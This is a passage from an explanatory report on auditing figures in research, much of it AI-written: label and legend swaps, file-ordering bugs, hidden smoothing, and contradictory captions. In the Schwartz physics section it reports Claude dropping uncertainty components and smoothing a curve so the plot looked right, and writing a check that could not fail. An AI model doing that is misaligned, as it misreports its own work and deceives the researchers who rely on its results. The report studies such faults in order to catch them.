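The repair needs checking as well. The common pandas call `pd.to_numeric` with `errors="coerce"` converts the values it can and turns the rest into missing values. Here "5,000" would become a missing value, and the curve would end at step 400 with an accuracy of 58%. It is safer to set the comma as the thousands separator when reading the file, and then count the points in the figure.

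An evenly spaced axis can be reasonable when only the order matters, but if the axis shows dates, most readers will take distance to mean time. Dutta's chart would have been accurate if its axis had been titled "rated statements, in order".

### Labels typed over the ticks

A script can also convert its steps correctly but label them wrongly. This happens when it lets matplotlib choose the tick positions and then replaces the tick labels with its own list. Matplotlib's documentation discourages using `set_xticklabels`, the function that replaces the labels, because ticks can move unless the script fixes them, and the labels "may end up in unexpected positions".

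If the script plots the four checkpoints as numbers and then supplies the labels 100, 200, 400 and 5,000, matplotlib's default settings place ticks at every thousand from −1,000 to 6,000, with the first and last outside the visible area. Matplotlib assigns the labels to the ticks from the left, so "100" goes to the invisible tick at −1,000, "200" to 0, "400" to 1,000 and "5,000" to 2,000. A reader who looks at the curve above "5,000" gets about 61% instead of 66%. The curve continues to the right over ticks with no labels.

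Spot-reading catches this fault because the value above the label is wrong. Searching the script for `set_xticklabels` finds the cause, and the fix given in the documentation is to set the positions and labels in a single call to `set_xticks`. Even then, any error in the list of labels will appear on the chart. If someone copied the list from an earlier run with checkpoints at 100, 200, 400 and 800, the last point will be labelled with the wrong step.

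Axis titles go wrong in a similar way. People and models often adapt an old script by changing the file and column it reads but not the title. Some leftover titles are easy to spot, such as "Accuracy (%)" on an axis that runs from 0.4 to 0.7. Others look plausible. "Step (thousands)" over plain step counts turns 5,000 steps into five million, and "Validation loss" over training losses makes a model look better on new data than it is. Spot-reading cannot catch a wrong metric name, since the plotted numbers match the stored ones. The auditor has to find the column that the plotting call reads and compare its name and units with the title. A script can avoid the problem by keeping one list that pairs each column with its title and unit, so that changing the column also changes the title.

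### Dutch official statistics

Suleymanli, Lageweg and colleagues (2025) found in *Are LLMs ready to help non-expert users to make charts* that dates stored as text were a recurring problem. They wrote 25 charting questions about seven tables from Statistics Netherlands, the Dutch statistics office, and gave them to eight models. One question asked for the monthly volume of raw cow's milk that farmers delivered between 2010 and 2015. The models had to write the whole script in one attempt, given only the column names, one sample row and a description of the table.

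The researchers graded each chart by hand with 22 yes-or-no checks: eight on visual design, seven on code and seven on data. The data checks covered, for example, whether the script had chosen the right columns, filtered them correctly and combined the values properly. On a scale of 0 to 10, the eight models averaged 8.3 for code, 6.5 for visual design and 5.9 for data. Data scores ranged from 4.86 for Llama 3.1, a small open model, to 7.37 for OpenAI's o1. In one test, the researchers asked four of the models to compare the number of newborn boys and girls across regions of the Caribbean Netherlands. Two grouped the births by year, one averaged all the regions together, and only o1 made the comparison correctly.

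The tables store dates as text, in a column called Periods. The models often plotted this column without converting it, which produced axes with the periods out of order and unevenly spaced. Suleymanli and colleagues do not count these cases. They list them as a visual problem, so the fault may have lowered a chart's visual score without affecting its data score. Some models tried to convert the periods into dates, but their scripts crashed because the format was non-standard.

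Some of the points lost on data may reflect the choice of table rather than the model's work. A separate search program picked the table for each question and ranked the right one first for only 36% of questions, though the researchers judged most of the other tables it picked to be good alternatives. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, but Suleymanli and colleagues attribute the disordered periods partly to matplotlib's handling of text, and suggest formatting the dates before a model sees the table.

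Claude 3.7 had a data score of 9.43 when it could run its code, look at the chart and revise it over up to 25 steps. The study has no single-attempt score for the same model, and Claude 3.5 scored 6.69, so some of the gain may come from the newer model. Still, a model that can open the file and look at its own plot has a much better chance of noticing a disordered axis. Written advice on chart design helped less. It raised o1's visual score from 7.50 to 7.80, but its data score fell from 7.37 to 7.03, a difference of six out of 175 checks that could easily be chance.

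### Reading the numbers back

The leancrew blogger needed the Warsh chart's values to redraw it, but he had only the picture. He gave it to Claude and asked for a file with all the points. The file had 30 points instead of 29, and eight negative values at the right-hand end instead of seven. When he asked Claude to correct these mistakes, it added new ones, so he fixed the file himself. ChatGPT did worse on the same task.

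He accepted that some values in his version might be off by a few tenths, because hawkishness ratings are imprecise anyway and he mainly wanted the dates in the right places. That was reasonable for a blog post about spacing, but in an audit, errors of that size could be as large as the differences being checked. A mismatch between the extracted values and the source data might then come from the extraction rather than the figure.

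This is one person's experience with one chart, and systematic tests better show how well models read plots. But the blogger caught the errors only because he counted the points himself, and counting would not have revealed a file with 29 points at the wrong heights. Where the source data exist, as Claude's ratings presumably did in Dutta's files, asking for them is safer than reconstructing them from the picture.

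## Legends that name the wrong curve

A swapped legend is the most damaging labelling fault, because it reverses the conclusion even though every value in the figure is right. In an invented example, a researcher wants to make a chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less ready to agree with users' mistaken claims. She uses steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it answers. She measures how often the ordinary model ("control") and the steered one agree with such claims over five turns of conversation.

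| Turn | Control | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 33% |
| 2 | 36% | 32% |
| 3 | 44% | 29% |
| 4 | 51% | 26% |
| 5 | 58% | 22% |

By turn 5, the steered model gives in 36 percentage points less often than the other model. If the legend swaps the two names, the figure shows the steered model giving in 36 points more often, so the reader's estimate is off by 72 points. A swap turns a difference of d into −d, so the error is always twice the real difference. A truncated axis exaggerates the difference but still shows the better model ahead.

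When a legend swaps the names of two curves, the plot still passes the order test, and its tick spacing and number of points are still correct. An auditor can read 22% off the falling curve, find 22% in the stored results and move on without noticing that the results file lists that value under the other curve's name.

Researchers catch some swapped legends because the result looks odd. This researcher expected steering to improve the model, so she would recheck the code if the chart showed it making things worse. If steering had really made the model worse, the same swap would have shown the improvement she hoped for, and she would have had little reason to check. Most swaps that reach print therefore probably favour the author's hypothesis.

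### Names matched by position

The shortest route to this fault takes three lines of code.

```python
for name, rows in df.groupby("condition"):
    ax.plot(rows["turn"], rows["rate"])
ax.legend(["steered", "control"])
```

The pandas function `groupby` sorts groups alphabetically by default, so the script draws the control curve first. But the person or model that wrote the list of legend names put the condition of interest first, so the control curve is labeled "steered". A copy of matplotlib's reference page, pydocs' `legend(*args, **kwargs)`, discourages passing `legend` only a list of names, because only the order links names to curves and the two "can easily be mixed up".

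A list of labels in the right order can still name the wrong curves. Suppose the script first draws a dashed horizontal line to mark the rate of an older model. Matplotlib counts that line as a plotted series, so the list `["control", "steered"]` labels the dashed line "control" and the control curve "steered", and leaves the steered curve unlabeled. Asking a model to add a reference line to a finished figure can cause this error even if the legend code stays the same.

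### Replacing a legend that seaborn built

Seaborn, a plotting library built on matplotlib, draws a grouped histogram and its legend in one call. The `hue` setting specifies which column determines the colours.

```python
ax = sns.histplot(data=df, x="score", hue="condition")
ax.legend(["control", "steered"])
```

The first line alone gives a correct legend because, in the copy of seaborn's source code on Gemfury, the library passes matplotlib each group's colour patch together with its name. The second line replaces that legend with one built by position, which swaps the names even if control comes first in the data. According to an answer to Ernesto's Stack Overflow question, *how to add hatches to histplot bars and legend*, the entries in seaborn 0.12.2's own legend run in the reverse order to the bars. The first name in the new list therefore goes to the last group. Other versions may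 behave differently, so an auditor should test the order on the installed one.

People add that second line to rename the groups or move the legend. Lightrun's *Not clear how to reposition seaborn.histplot legend* reproduces a complaint from a user who had trouble moving histogram legends. According to an answer to Woland72's *customizing legend in seaborn histplot subplots*, Matplotlib's usual function for fetching a legend's entries returns empty lists for these histograms, so typing the names by hand can look easier. The same answer recommends setting `hue_order`, which fixes the order of the groups. It is safer still to rename the groups in the data before plotting and to move the legend with seaborn's `move_legend`, which keeps each name with its colour.

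Without `hue_order`, seaborn takes text groups in the order in which they first appear in the table. A model that sees only the column names and one sample row, as in Suleymanli and colleagues' test on Dutch statistics, cannot know that order. (Seaborn's own legends have had bugs as well: seaborn's *v0.11.2 (August 2021)* (2021) lists a fix for wrong entries where marker size carries the data.)

### Files in arbitrary order: the Willoughby–Hoye scripts

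Experiments often write one file per condition, and a script then collects them with Python's `glob` function, which lists the files whose names match a pattern.

```python
for path, name in zip(glob.glob("runs/*.csv"), ["control", "steered"]):
    rows = pd.read_csv(path)
    ax.plot(rows["turn"], rows["rate"], label=name)
```

This script attaches each name as it draws the curve, but `glob` doesn't guarantee any particular order, so the legend can be right on the researcher's laptop and swapped on the server.

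A well-documented case of this fault comes from chemistry. It involved a table of numbers rather than a legend, but the cause was the same. To identify a molecule, chemists compare its measured NMR (nuclear magnetic resonance) shifts with the shifts they calculate for candidate structures. A flexible molecule takes several shapes, so the calculated shift has to be an average over the shapes, with most weight on those of lowest energy. Willoughby (2013), in *nmr-data_compilation.py*, computes this average. The weight of shape i is

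w_i = exp(−E_i / RT) / Σ_j exp(−E_j / RT),

where E_i is the shape's energy above the lowest one, R is the gas constant and T is 298 kelvin, which makes RT about 0.59 kilocalories per mole. The energies and the shifts come from two separate files for each shape.

Suppose a molecule has two shapes whose energies differ by 1 kilocalorie per mole, with weights of 84% and 16%. If the shifts are 174 for the low-energy shape and 170 for the other, the weighted average is 173.4. A script that pairs each shape's energy with the other's shift returns 170.6 without raising an error, and both values look like reasonable shifts.

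The script could make this mistake. It collected all the output files with `glob`, left them unsorted, split them into an energy list and a shift list, and joined the lists by position. It also extracted each shape's number from the file names and stored it in both lists, but never compared the numbers.

Yuheng Luo, a graduate student at the University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa, found the problem in the summer of 2019. According to Vice's *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, he was verifying the results of Philip Williams's group on compounds from cyanobacteria and could not reproduce their numbers. The group ran the scripts on four operating systems. Computing's *Programming error in a particular set of Python scripts* gives the results for one calculated shift:

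| Operating system | Calculated shift |
|---|---|
| Windows 10 | 173.2 |
| macOS Mavericks | 173.2 |
| macOS Mojave | 172.7 |
| Ubuntu 16 | 172.4 |

The correct value is 173.2. The worst error is 0.8, less than half a percent, which nobody would notice without comparing against a second machine. *Characterization of Leptazolines A-D, Polar Oxazolines from the Cyanobacterium Leptolyngbya sp* (Bhandari Neupane, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) reported the flaw along with the new compounds and warned that it could lead to incorrect conclusions.

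The number of affected studies is unknown. Williams estimated that 150 to 160 may have been affected, according to Computing. That is close to the 158 citations of the 2014 article that introduced the scripts, but Vice points out that not every study that cited the article used them. One chemist who had cited it told Vice that his group had not. Published papers rarely name the operating system, so readers can't tell from them which studies were affected.

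People wrote these scripts years before language models wrote research code. According to Computing, Willoughby said the scripts had worked six years earlier because the operating system handled the sorting. Python's documentation did not then clearly state that the order depends on the platform. That warning dates from 2016, according to *A Code Glitch May Have Caused Errors*, a thread on Python's discussion forum.

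The repaired script, *nmr-data_compilation.py* (Willoughby, Luo and Sun, 2019), sorts the file list. It also compares the shape numbers in the two lists and stops with a message if they differ or if a file is missing. *Nature Protocols* published an addendum to the original article in July 2020.

In November 2019, Python's developers debated whether `glob` should sort its results. Bucher (2019) proposed the change in *Deterministic globbing*, and Nathaniel Smith measured about 4% extra processor time in the worst case. Raymond Hettinger objected that sorting would only mask the weakness of code that matches by position, which would still break when a file was renamed, added or removed. Guido van Rossum, Python's creator, rejected the proposal, so scripts that need sorted results still have to sort them.

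Hettinger's objection applies to plots too. If the researcher sorts her two files and later adds a third called `baseline.csv`, the new file sorts first. The baseline curve is then labeled "control", the control curve is labeled "steered", and `zip` silently drops the steered run. The advice in the forum thread is to loop over one set of files, build the matching file's name from each, and stop if that file doesn't exist. The equivalent in a plotting script is to take the label from the file's name, with `label=Path(path).stem`.

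There seem to be no documented cases from 2025 or 2026 of a model-written script swapping the legend in a published figure, and no published corrections of such a figure. The VisAudit benchmark swaps legends deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that the mistake is rare, because readers can't see a swap without the source data and a correction notice doesn't have to mention who or what wrote the code.

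### Numbers sorted as text

Sorting filenames that contain numbers can also lead to mislabeled curves. Python compares text one character at a time, so `step_1000.csv` comes before `step_200.csv` because "1" comes before "2". If a researcher saves a model's results at steps 200, 400 and 1,000, then plots the files in sorted order with the labels 200, 400 and 1000, all three curves get the wrong label.

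| File, in sorted order | Label it receives | Accuracy on the last test |
|---|---|---|
| step_1000 | 200 | 66% |
| step_200 | 400 | 50% |
| step_400 | 1000 | 58% |

All three legend names are wrong. Accuracy rises with training, from 50% to 58% to 66%, but the figure shows it falling from 66% to 50% and then recovering to 58%. A researcher who trusted the legend could easily write a paragraph explaining a dip that isn't in the data.

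The script works while every step number has the same number of digits, so it may run correctly for weeks and fail when training passes step 1,000. Seeds and layers do the same on reaching 10. Padding the names with zeros (`step_0200`) avoids the problem, as does sorting by the number itself:

```python
files = sorted(files, key=lambda p: int(Path(p).stem.split("_")[1]))
```

The repaired chemistry script also sorts its file names as text, which is harmless because the two lists only need to be in the same order, even if that order isn't numerical.

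### Colours that change meaning between panels

Matplotlib restarts its colour sequence in every panel. If the left panel shows the control and the steered model, the control is blue and the steered model is orange. If the right panel shows only the steered model, at two strengths, the weaker one is blue. Many figures save space by putting a single legend in the left panel, so the reader takes the blue curve on the right for the control, although each panel is correct on its own.

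The remedy is a dictionary that gives each group one colour, which the script looks up by name each time it draws. EG Film (2023), in *why don't the multiple stacked histplot bars match the legend*, had such a dictionary (green for positive comments, blue for neutral and red for negative) but passed seaborn only `colors.values()`, which drops the names. Seaborn then assigns the colours in the order the groups appear in the data, so a file that starts with a negative comment would show negative comments in green.

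EG Film complained that the legend's colours did not match the bars. The suggested fix was to stack the bars, which suggests that overlap caused the mismatch. By default, seaborn draws the groups as translucent layers, and where two overlap, they blend into a colour that isn't in the legend.

### Which curve moves?

An auditor can detect a swap between two curves by reading the point where they are furthest apart. The auditor starts from a name in the legend, follows its colour to the curve, and reads the value there. In the steering figure, the curves are furthest apart at turn 5, where the curve named "control" should be at 58%. If it is at 22%, the legend is swapped. A reading error of 10 points would not hide the swap.

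The same reading at turn 1 can't show which curve is which, because the stored values are 31% and 33% and most people can't read a chart that finely. The curves cross soon afterwards, and at a crossing the value matches both names. A reading distinguishes two curves only if its error is smaller than half the gap between them. With more than two curves, the auditor has to check all but one, because a swap between two of them leaves the others correct.

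Some curves stay too close together to tell apart, and histograms are hard to read anyway. If the script is available, the auditor can add a constant to one series in a copy of the data, rerun the script, and see which labelled curve moves.

```python
test = df.copy()
test.loc[test["condition"] == "steered", "rate"] += 100
```

The auditor then runs the plotting code on `test`. The curve named "steered" should move clear of the other. If the curve named "control" moves instead, the legend is swapped. The constant should be larger than the range of the data so that the shift is easy to see. For a histogram, the auditor adds the constant to the steered scores, and the bars named "steered" should move to the right.

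Some scripts need a variation of this test. If the code subtracts each curve's starting value, the constant cancels out, so the auditor should change only the last row. If the axis has fixed limits, the altered curve leaves the picture, and its name is the one in the legend with no visible curve. If the script draws the best model first but takes the legend names from a typed list, the constant can change the ranking and swap names that were correct in the original figure. This swap still matters because the next run could change the ranking too.

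When a script reads a folder of files, the auditor should make the change in a copy of the folder. `glob` may list the copy in a different order, so the auditor should first plot the unaltered copy and compare it with the original figure. This still tests the script on only one machine, and regenerating the figure on a second operating system, which is in effect how Luo found the chemistry fault, is a broader test.

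A script can avoid most of these faults by taking each series' name from the data and attaching it when drawing the series.

```python
for name, rows in df.groupby("condition"):
    ax.plot(rows["turn"], rows["rate"], label=name)
ax.legend()
```

Changing the order of the groups now changes the order of the legend entries, but not which curve each one names. If the figure needs friendlier names, the script can look them up in a dictionary, for example `label=display[name]`. For the rare plots where the script can't label the series, Matplotlib's *Legend guide* shows how to pass the drawn lines and their names together, which at least makes the pairing visible in the code. Someone still has to type the two lists in matching order, so the auditor should check the pairing with a reading or a constant.

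## Smoothing that hides instability: Claude's uncertainty band in a physics paper

A correctly labeled curve can still have the wrong shape. In December 2025, Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, spent two weeks supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in particle physics. He gave it only typed instructions and never edited a file himself. In *Vibe physics*, an essay on Anthropic's website, Schwartz (2026) describes how the model made a plot look right by removing the parts that didn't.

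The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when an electron and a positron collide. Theorists predict how often each value occurs, but just above C = 3/4 the standard approximation gives a meaningless spike. Schwartz's paper was meant to replace the spike with a usable curve.

A prediction of this kind needs a band showing how far off it might be. The calculation keeps only the first terms of an infinite series and depends on energy scales that the theorist chooses. The full series would give the same answer for any choice, so how much the shortened series changes with the scales is a rough guide to the size of the missing terms. Theorists usually halve and double each scale, redraw the curve each time, and shade the area between the highest and lowest results. Schwartz asked for a band that covered variations in the hard scale (the collision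 itself), the jet scale (the narrow sprays of particles that leave it) and the soft scale (low-energy radiation).

The uncertainty band looked excellent, but Claude had introduced two data errors. It had dropped the hard variations because they were too large, then adjusted the curve because it wasn't smooth enough.

Schwartz had already caught the model adjusting parameters to make plots match. It fixed these faults, and after a couple more days it searched for mistakes and found none. Schwartz writes that he then realised he would have to check every step himself.

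### Two versions of the band

*Next-to-Leading Logarithmic Resummation for the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder in e+e− Annihilation* (Schwartz, 2025), a draft dated 22 December 2025 and available online, lists Claude as co-author. It has a figure with an uncertainty band. Schwartz doesn't say whether this is the plot he calls faked, but it has the first of the two faults.

One section of the draft lists the hard scale among the quantities to halve and double. Fifteen pages later, another section holds it fixed because varying it moved the result by an "unphysically large" 70% or so. The figure's caption mentions neither the omission nor the 70%. It describes the band as the envelope of 243 variations, which sounds exhaustive, but these are the combinations of three settings for each of five other parameters (3^5). The draft gives an uncertainty of 15–20%, so including the hard scale would have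 made the band several times as wide.

The published paper, *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), uses the same level of approximation as the draft. It varies the hard scale from half to twice its central value and again reports an uncertainty of about 15–20%. The 70% swing was therefore probably caused by an error elsewhere in the calculation, and if so, the model had deleted the best evidence of it.

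The published version also shows a small jump in the curve at C = 3/4, which someone tidying the plot might have hidden. The text points out the jump and explains it as a limit of the approximation.

Comparing the figure with the draft's tables would have raised questions. One table gives the height of the curve at C = 0.76 as about 80, with an uncertainty of 25%, while the figure's axis for the same quantity ends at 0.5. The draft calls these values schematic, but a discrepancy of at least a factor of 160 still needs an explanation.

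### Agreement with expectation

Schwartz's checking turned up a much larger error in the paper's central formula, which the model had carried over from a different physical system. He needed hours to confirm this, but the model fixed it after a short instruction to derive the missing piece from first principles. He also took the model through the field's standard cross-checks, such as whether the answer stays the same when an arbitrary scale changes and whether it reduces to known results in simple cases. Each check exposed more bugs, and getting the results right took about a week.

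He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. Agreement among the three models was a good sign but didn't guarantee that a calculation was correct, since he found a few places where all three had missed terms.

The corrected plot looked similar to the faked one. Its appearance therefore could not have told Schwartz which one to trust.

Suppose a calculation has an even chance of being right, and that a right calculation gives a plausible plot 90% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. A plausible plot then raises the chance that the calculation is right from 50% to 82%. But if whoever makes the plot keeps adjusting it until it looks plausible, so that a wrong calculation also gives a plausible plot 90% of the time, the chance stays at 50%. A plot that matches expectations is evidence that the calculation is right only if a wrong calculation would have been less likely to produce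 such a plot.

Some tests can't fail. According to output that Schwartz quotes from the model, one of its formulas multiplied the expected answer by a factor, so it returned the expected answer whenever the factor was 1. The published paper has a better test, which sets the full formula's scales nearly equal and checks whether the formula reproduces a result that others had already derived.

For a band, the auditor can adapt the test for swapped legends and change one component at a time. If the caption says that the band includes the hard scale, multiplying the hard scale by ten should visibly change the band. If the band doesn't change, that component is missing. It also helps if the script prints the band's width with each component left out, because an author who drops one then also has to delete a line from the printed record.

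The same fault can occur in machine learning, where error bars usually show the spread between seeds. Suppose five runs end with accuracies of 70, 71, 72, 73 and 41%. The standard deviation is 13.7 points. If a script discards the 41% run as an outlier, the reported standard deviation falls to 1.3 points, and the method looks reliable even though one run in five failed.

Schwartz's essay is one person's account, published on the website of the company that makes the model, and he is enthusiastic about the overall result. Neither the venue nor his enthusiasm gives him a reason to invent these faults, and the December draft independently supports part of what he describes.

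### The exponential moving average

The model changed the physics curve without saying so. Training curves often go through a similar change openly, when a dashboard or script smooths them, and many researchers no longer notice it. The usual method is the exponential moving average, whose formula is

s(t) = α s(t−1) + (1 − α) x(t),

where x(t) is the new value, s(t) is the smoothed value, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. A larger α gives a smoother curve.

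If a loss stays at 1.0 for a long time, jumps to 5.0 for one step and returns to 1.0, the smoothed curve peaks at 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 5.0 = 1.4 with α = 0.9. With α = 0.99, it peaks at 1.04, a rise that would be hard to notice on a noisy curve. Smoothing shrinks a one-step spike to a fraction 1 − α of its height and spreads it over the steps that follow. About half of the bump remains after 7 steps at α = 0.9, and after 69 steps at α = 0.99.

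The formula also needs a starting value. If s starts at zero and α = 0.9, a first loss of 1.0 is smoothed to 0.1. *Exponentially Weighted Averages*, a thread on a course forum, quotes the derivation of the standard correction. After t steps at a constant value c, the average is c(1 − α^t), so dividing by 1 − α^t restores c.

Other scripts start the average from the first value, which can give a very different curve. Suppose a loss is 10 at the first step and 2 from then on, and α is 0.99. After 100 steps, the average that started from the first value is 5.0, while the corrected one is 2.05. The caption "smoothed with α = 0.99" would be accurate for both curves.

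In the formula above, α is the weight of the previous smoothed value, but in pandas, the `alpha` setting of the `ewm` function is the weight of the new value. Smoothing with α = 0.99 therefore requires `alpha=0.01`. A script that passes 0.99 hardly smooths at all, and the loss spike appears at 4.96.

### Delay, and values from the future

An exponential moving average uses no future values, so it lags behind a changing curve. On a steady slope the lag is α/(1 − α) steps, which is 9 steps at α = 0.9 and 99 at α = 0.99. If the loss falls by 0.01 per step, the curve smoothed at α = 0.99 is about one unit too high. Anyone who compares a smoothed training loss with an unsmoothed validation loss may conclude that the model does better on new data than on its training data, when the lag alone causes the gap.

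If a reward drops to a new level and stays there, the smoothed curve at α = 0.99 takes 69 steps to fall halfway to the new level, so an auditor who dates the drop from the figure will place it too late.

In *Uniform Smoothing Is Better Than Exponential Smoothing*, the blogger morganredding objects to this lag and recommends a plain average over the last k values. On a straight slope, the plain average is no better, because a window of 199 steps removes as much random noise as exponential smoothing with α = 0.99 and lags by the same 99 steps. It does better on curves that fall steeply and then flatten, as training losses usually do. The window drops the high early values after 199 steps, while the exponential average still gives about 13% of its weight to values at least that old.

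Centring the window on each point removes the lag on a straight slope, but the curve then uses future values. Suppose a researcher changes the training data at step 500 and the reward collapses immediately. With a centred window of 101 steps, the smoothed curve begins to fall at step 450, so a reader would conclude that the collapse came first and that the new data could not have caused it. A backward-looking average would show the fall late, but not before the change. For any figure that marks an intervention, the auditor should find out which kind of window the script used.

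### What dashboards do by default

Many training curves in papers and slides come from a dashboard, a web page that plots a run's measurements during training. One dashboard, TensorBoard, offers only exponential smoothing, according to morganredding. Another, Weights & Biases, matched its exponential average to TensorBoard's, including the start-up correction, but now uses a time-weighted version by default. A third, SwanLab, also has a time-weighted version, which accounts for how densely the points lie along the axis, according to SwanLab. This matters when checkpoints are unevenly spaced, as in the earlier example's steps 100, 200, 400 and 5,000, because the plain formula treats a gap of 4,600 steps like a gap of 100.

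By default, Weights & Biases helpfully draws the unsmoothed data as a faint line behind the smoothed one. But that line doesn't always include every point, because long runs have more points than a chart can show and the dashboard has to reduce their number first.

Whether a spike shows up in a plotted line depends on how the dashboard reduces the number of points. Trainy, which makes a dashboard called Pluto, gives an example that plots the size of a model's training updates (the gradient norm) over 6,000 steps. When the dashboard draws the average of each group of neighbouring steps, the line stays flat near 1.0 and the spikes appear only in a shaded band between each group's lowest and highest values. When it draws selected real points instead, the line itself shows the spikes.

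By default, Weights & Biases uses *Point aggregation*, which computes the minimum, maximum and average of each group, and it lists preserving spikes as an advantage of this mode. But it leaves the shading off by default, so an unadjusted chart may show only the line. The alternative mode draws 1,500 randomly chosen points, and Weights & Biases warns that this makes spikes harder to spot. In a run of 100,000 steps, a spike that lasts one step has a 1.5% chance of appearing, and one that lasts 20 steps has about a 26% chance.

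Weights & Biases plots 1,000 sampled points, according to its support page, and these points can change when the user refreshes the page. One screenshot of a run may therefore show a spike that another omits. Lightrun's *Default Line Plot sometimes does not show outliers, even without enabled smoothing* reproduces a user's complaint that a spike was missing although smoothing was off. In that case, the time per training step jumped at step 1,564, but the chart of data-loading time had a point at step 1,563 and none at step 1,564.

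The order of smoothing and grouping also matters. According to Weights & Biases, the plain exponential average usually runs over the full history, but it runs after grouping when the chart samples points, combines several runs or has a time axis. A weight of 0.99 then spans about a hundred groups instead of a hundred steps. If each group holds 50 steps, the curve responds 50 times as slowly as its setting suggests. For a published figure, it is safer to download the raw log and smooth it in a script, which Weights & Biases also suggests to anyone who needs exact values from a long run.

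### Short events in alignment experiments

Alignment researchers often care about events that last only a few steps. In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its outputs, the reward can collapse and recover. A model can also produce a short burst of unsafe outputs while learning something else. The invented numbers below show how such events would look after smoothing, with the loss spike for comparison.

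| Event | Raw extreme | α = 0.9 | α = 0.99 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss rises from 1.0 to 5.0 for 1 step | 5.0 | 1.4 | 1.04 | 1.004 |
| Reward falls from 0.80 to 0 for 20 steps | 0 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Unsafe outputs rise from 0% to 40% for 5 steps | 40% | 16% | 2% | 0.2% |

At α = 0.99, the reward collapse looks like an ordinary dip, and a reader would not guess that the model had earned no reward for 20 steps. Averaging over seeds makes the dip even smaller. If one seed out of five collapses, the smoothed mean falls only from 0.80 to 0.77. But a collapse in one run of five is a warning that the next run might not recover, and a researcher who sees it would probably lower the learning rate or train more seeds.

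The unsafe outputs are more serious. If the model writes 100 outputs per step, the burst contains 200 unsafe ones. A team that requires the rate to stay below 5% would see a peak of 2% on the smoothed curve and conclude that training had met the requirement. The average is also the wrong quantity here, because a team saves and deploys the model from a single step. A checkpoint saved during the burst would have an unsafe rate of 40%, and no checkpoint would have the 2% rate shown on the smoothed curve.

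### Finding smoothing that nobody mentioned

The quickest test is to find the highest and lowest values in the raw log and check that they appear in the figure. A loss log with a maximum of 5.0 should produce a curve that reaches 5.0. If the curve never rises above 1.4, the data has been smoothed, sampled or cut. This is spot-reading at the points that smoothing distorts most. Readings at typical points would match the log and would not reveal the fault.

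If the log is unavailable, the shape of the curve can reveal smoothing. An exponential average turns a one-step spike into a sharp rise followed by a slow, curved decline. If the script is available, searching it for `ewm`, `rolling`, `convolve`, `gaussian_filter1d` and `savgol_filter` will find the most common ways to smooth in Python, but would miss a hand-written loop.

Sometimes only the smoothed values have survived. Rearranging the formula recovers the raw ones:

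x(t) = (s(t) − α s(t−1)) / (1 − α).

For the loss spike at α = 0.99, this gives (1.04 − 0.99 × 1.0) / 0.01 = 5.0. It works well on stored numbers if the auditor knows α and is far enough from the start that the correction doesn't matter. It doesn't work on values read off the picture, because with α = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in each of the two readings can shift the result by 2, half the height of the spike.

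### When smoothing is justified

Raw training curves can be so noisy that they hide differences that matter to the reader. Suppose two runs differ by 0.05 in loss, and random variation between batches moves each value by about 0.2. The raw curves would mislead too, because they overlap so much that a reader would conclude the runs were equally good. Smoothing with α = 0.99 cuts the noise to about 0.014, which makes the gap visible.

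Smoothing also makes a curve look steadier than it is. Neighbouring points on a smoothed curve share most of their data, so they rise and fall together, and noise alone can look like a trend. As morganredding points out, people tend to read the points as independent. The post recommends plain averages partly because each point then has a familiar sample size, so the author can draw a 95% confidence interval around it. The interval is only approximate when the training loss is still changing within the window, but it shows whether two curves differ much more reliably than judging by eye.

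Smoothing is a reasonable display choice if the reader can see what it removed, so the raw values should appear behind the smoothed curve in a paler shade of the same colour.

```python
smooth = df["reward"].ewm(alpha=0.01).mean()
ax.plot(df["step"], df["reward"], color="tab:blue", alpha=0.25)
ax.plot(df["step"], smooth, color="tab:blue", label="reward, smoothed")
```

The `alpha=0.25` in the second line sets transparency, not smoothing. The axis has to be tall enough for the raw values. A model asked to make the trend clearer may fit the axis to the smoothed curve, which cuts off the extremes. The *Line plots* settings in Weights & Biases also include an option that leaves outliers out of the scaling. If the log is too long to draw every point, a band from the minimum to the maximum of each group of points keeps the spikes.

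The caption should give the smoothing method, its weight, and whether it was applied to the full log or a sample. All curves in a comparison need the same setting, since heavier smoothing makes a run look more stable. The caption or the text should also report the extremes, with the step and the seed, for example: "Exponential moving average, weight 0.99, over all 10,000 steps; lowest reward in any step 0.00 (seed 3, step 6,214)." The script should compute those numbers from the raw log so that they stay current when someone reruns the experiment.

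Even a well-labelled smoothed curve is the wrong evidence for a claim about the worst case. "The rate of unsafe outputs never exceeded 5%" describes the largest raw value, which takes one line of code to find.

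## Captions that contradict their figures: the AI Scientist-v2 papers

A plot can match its source data exactly and still have a false caption. AI Scientist-v2, a system built in 2025 by the Tokyo company Sakana AI and several universities, produced an unusually well-documented set of such captions. Given a broad topic, it proposes an idea, writes and runs the experiments, draws the figures and writes the paper. Its developers, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), submitted three of its papers to a workshop and later published them with their own comments in the margins, many of which concern figures.

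### How the system made its figures

AI Scientist-v2 tried many versions of an experiment. For each, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plan and a Python script that saved its losses and accuracies to files as arrays. The system then wrote plotting code that read those files. GPT-4o reviewed the plot images, and if it reported an unclear label, a missing legend or a misleading picture, the system marked that version as buggy.

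In a separate step, a model wrote one script to draw all the final figures, working from the earlier plotting code, summaries of the experiments and the paths of the stored files. Its prompt told it to load the files and not to "hallucinate data". The blogger codepointer, in *[AI-Scientist-v2] Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured in Nature*, points out that the model received the paths of the data files but not their contents, so it had no arrays to miscopy. This protects well against data errors, and none of the margin comments reports a plotted value that differs from the stored one.

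The captions had less protection against errors. The writing model received the research idea, the summaries, the plotting script, the image filenames and GPT-4o's descriptions of the plots, but the published prompt doesn't include the images. After the first draft, the system took a screenshot of each figure with its caption and collected the passages that mentioned the figure. GPT-4o assessed whether the figure, caption and passages agreed, and the writing model revised the draft.

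### One paper above the threshold

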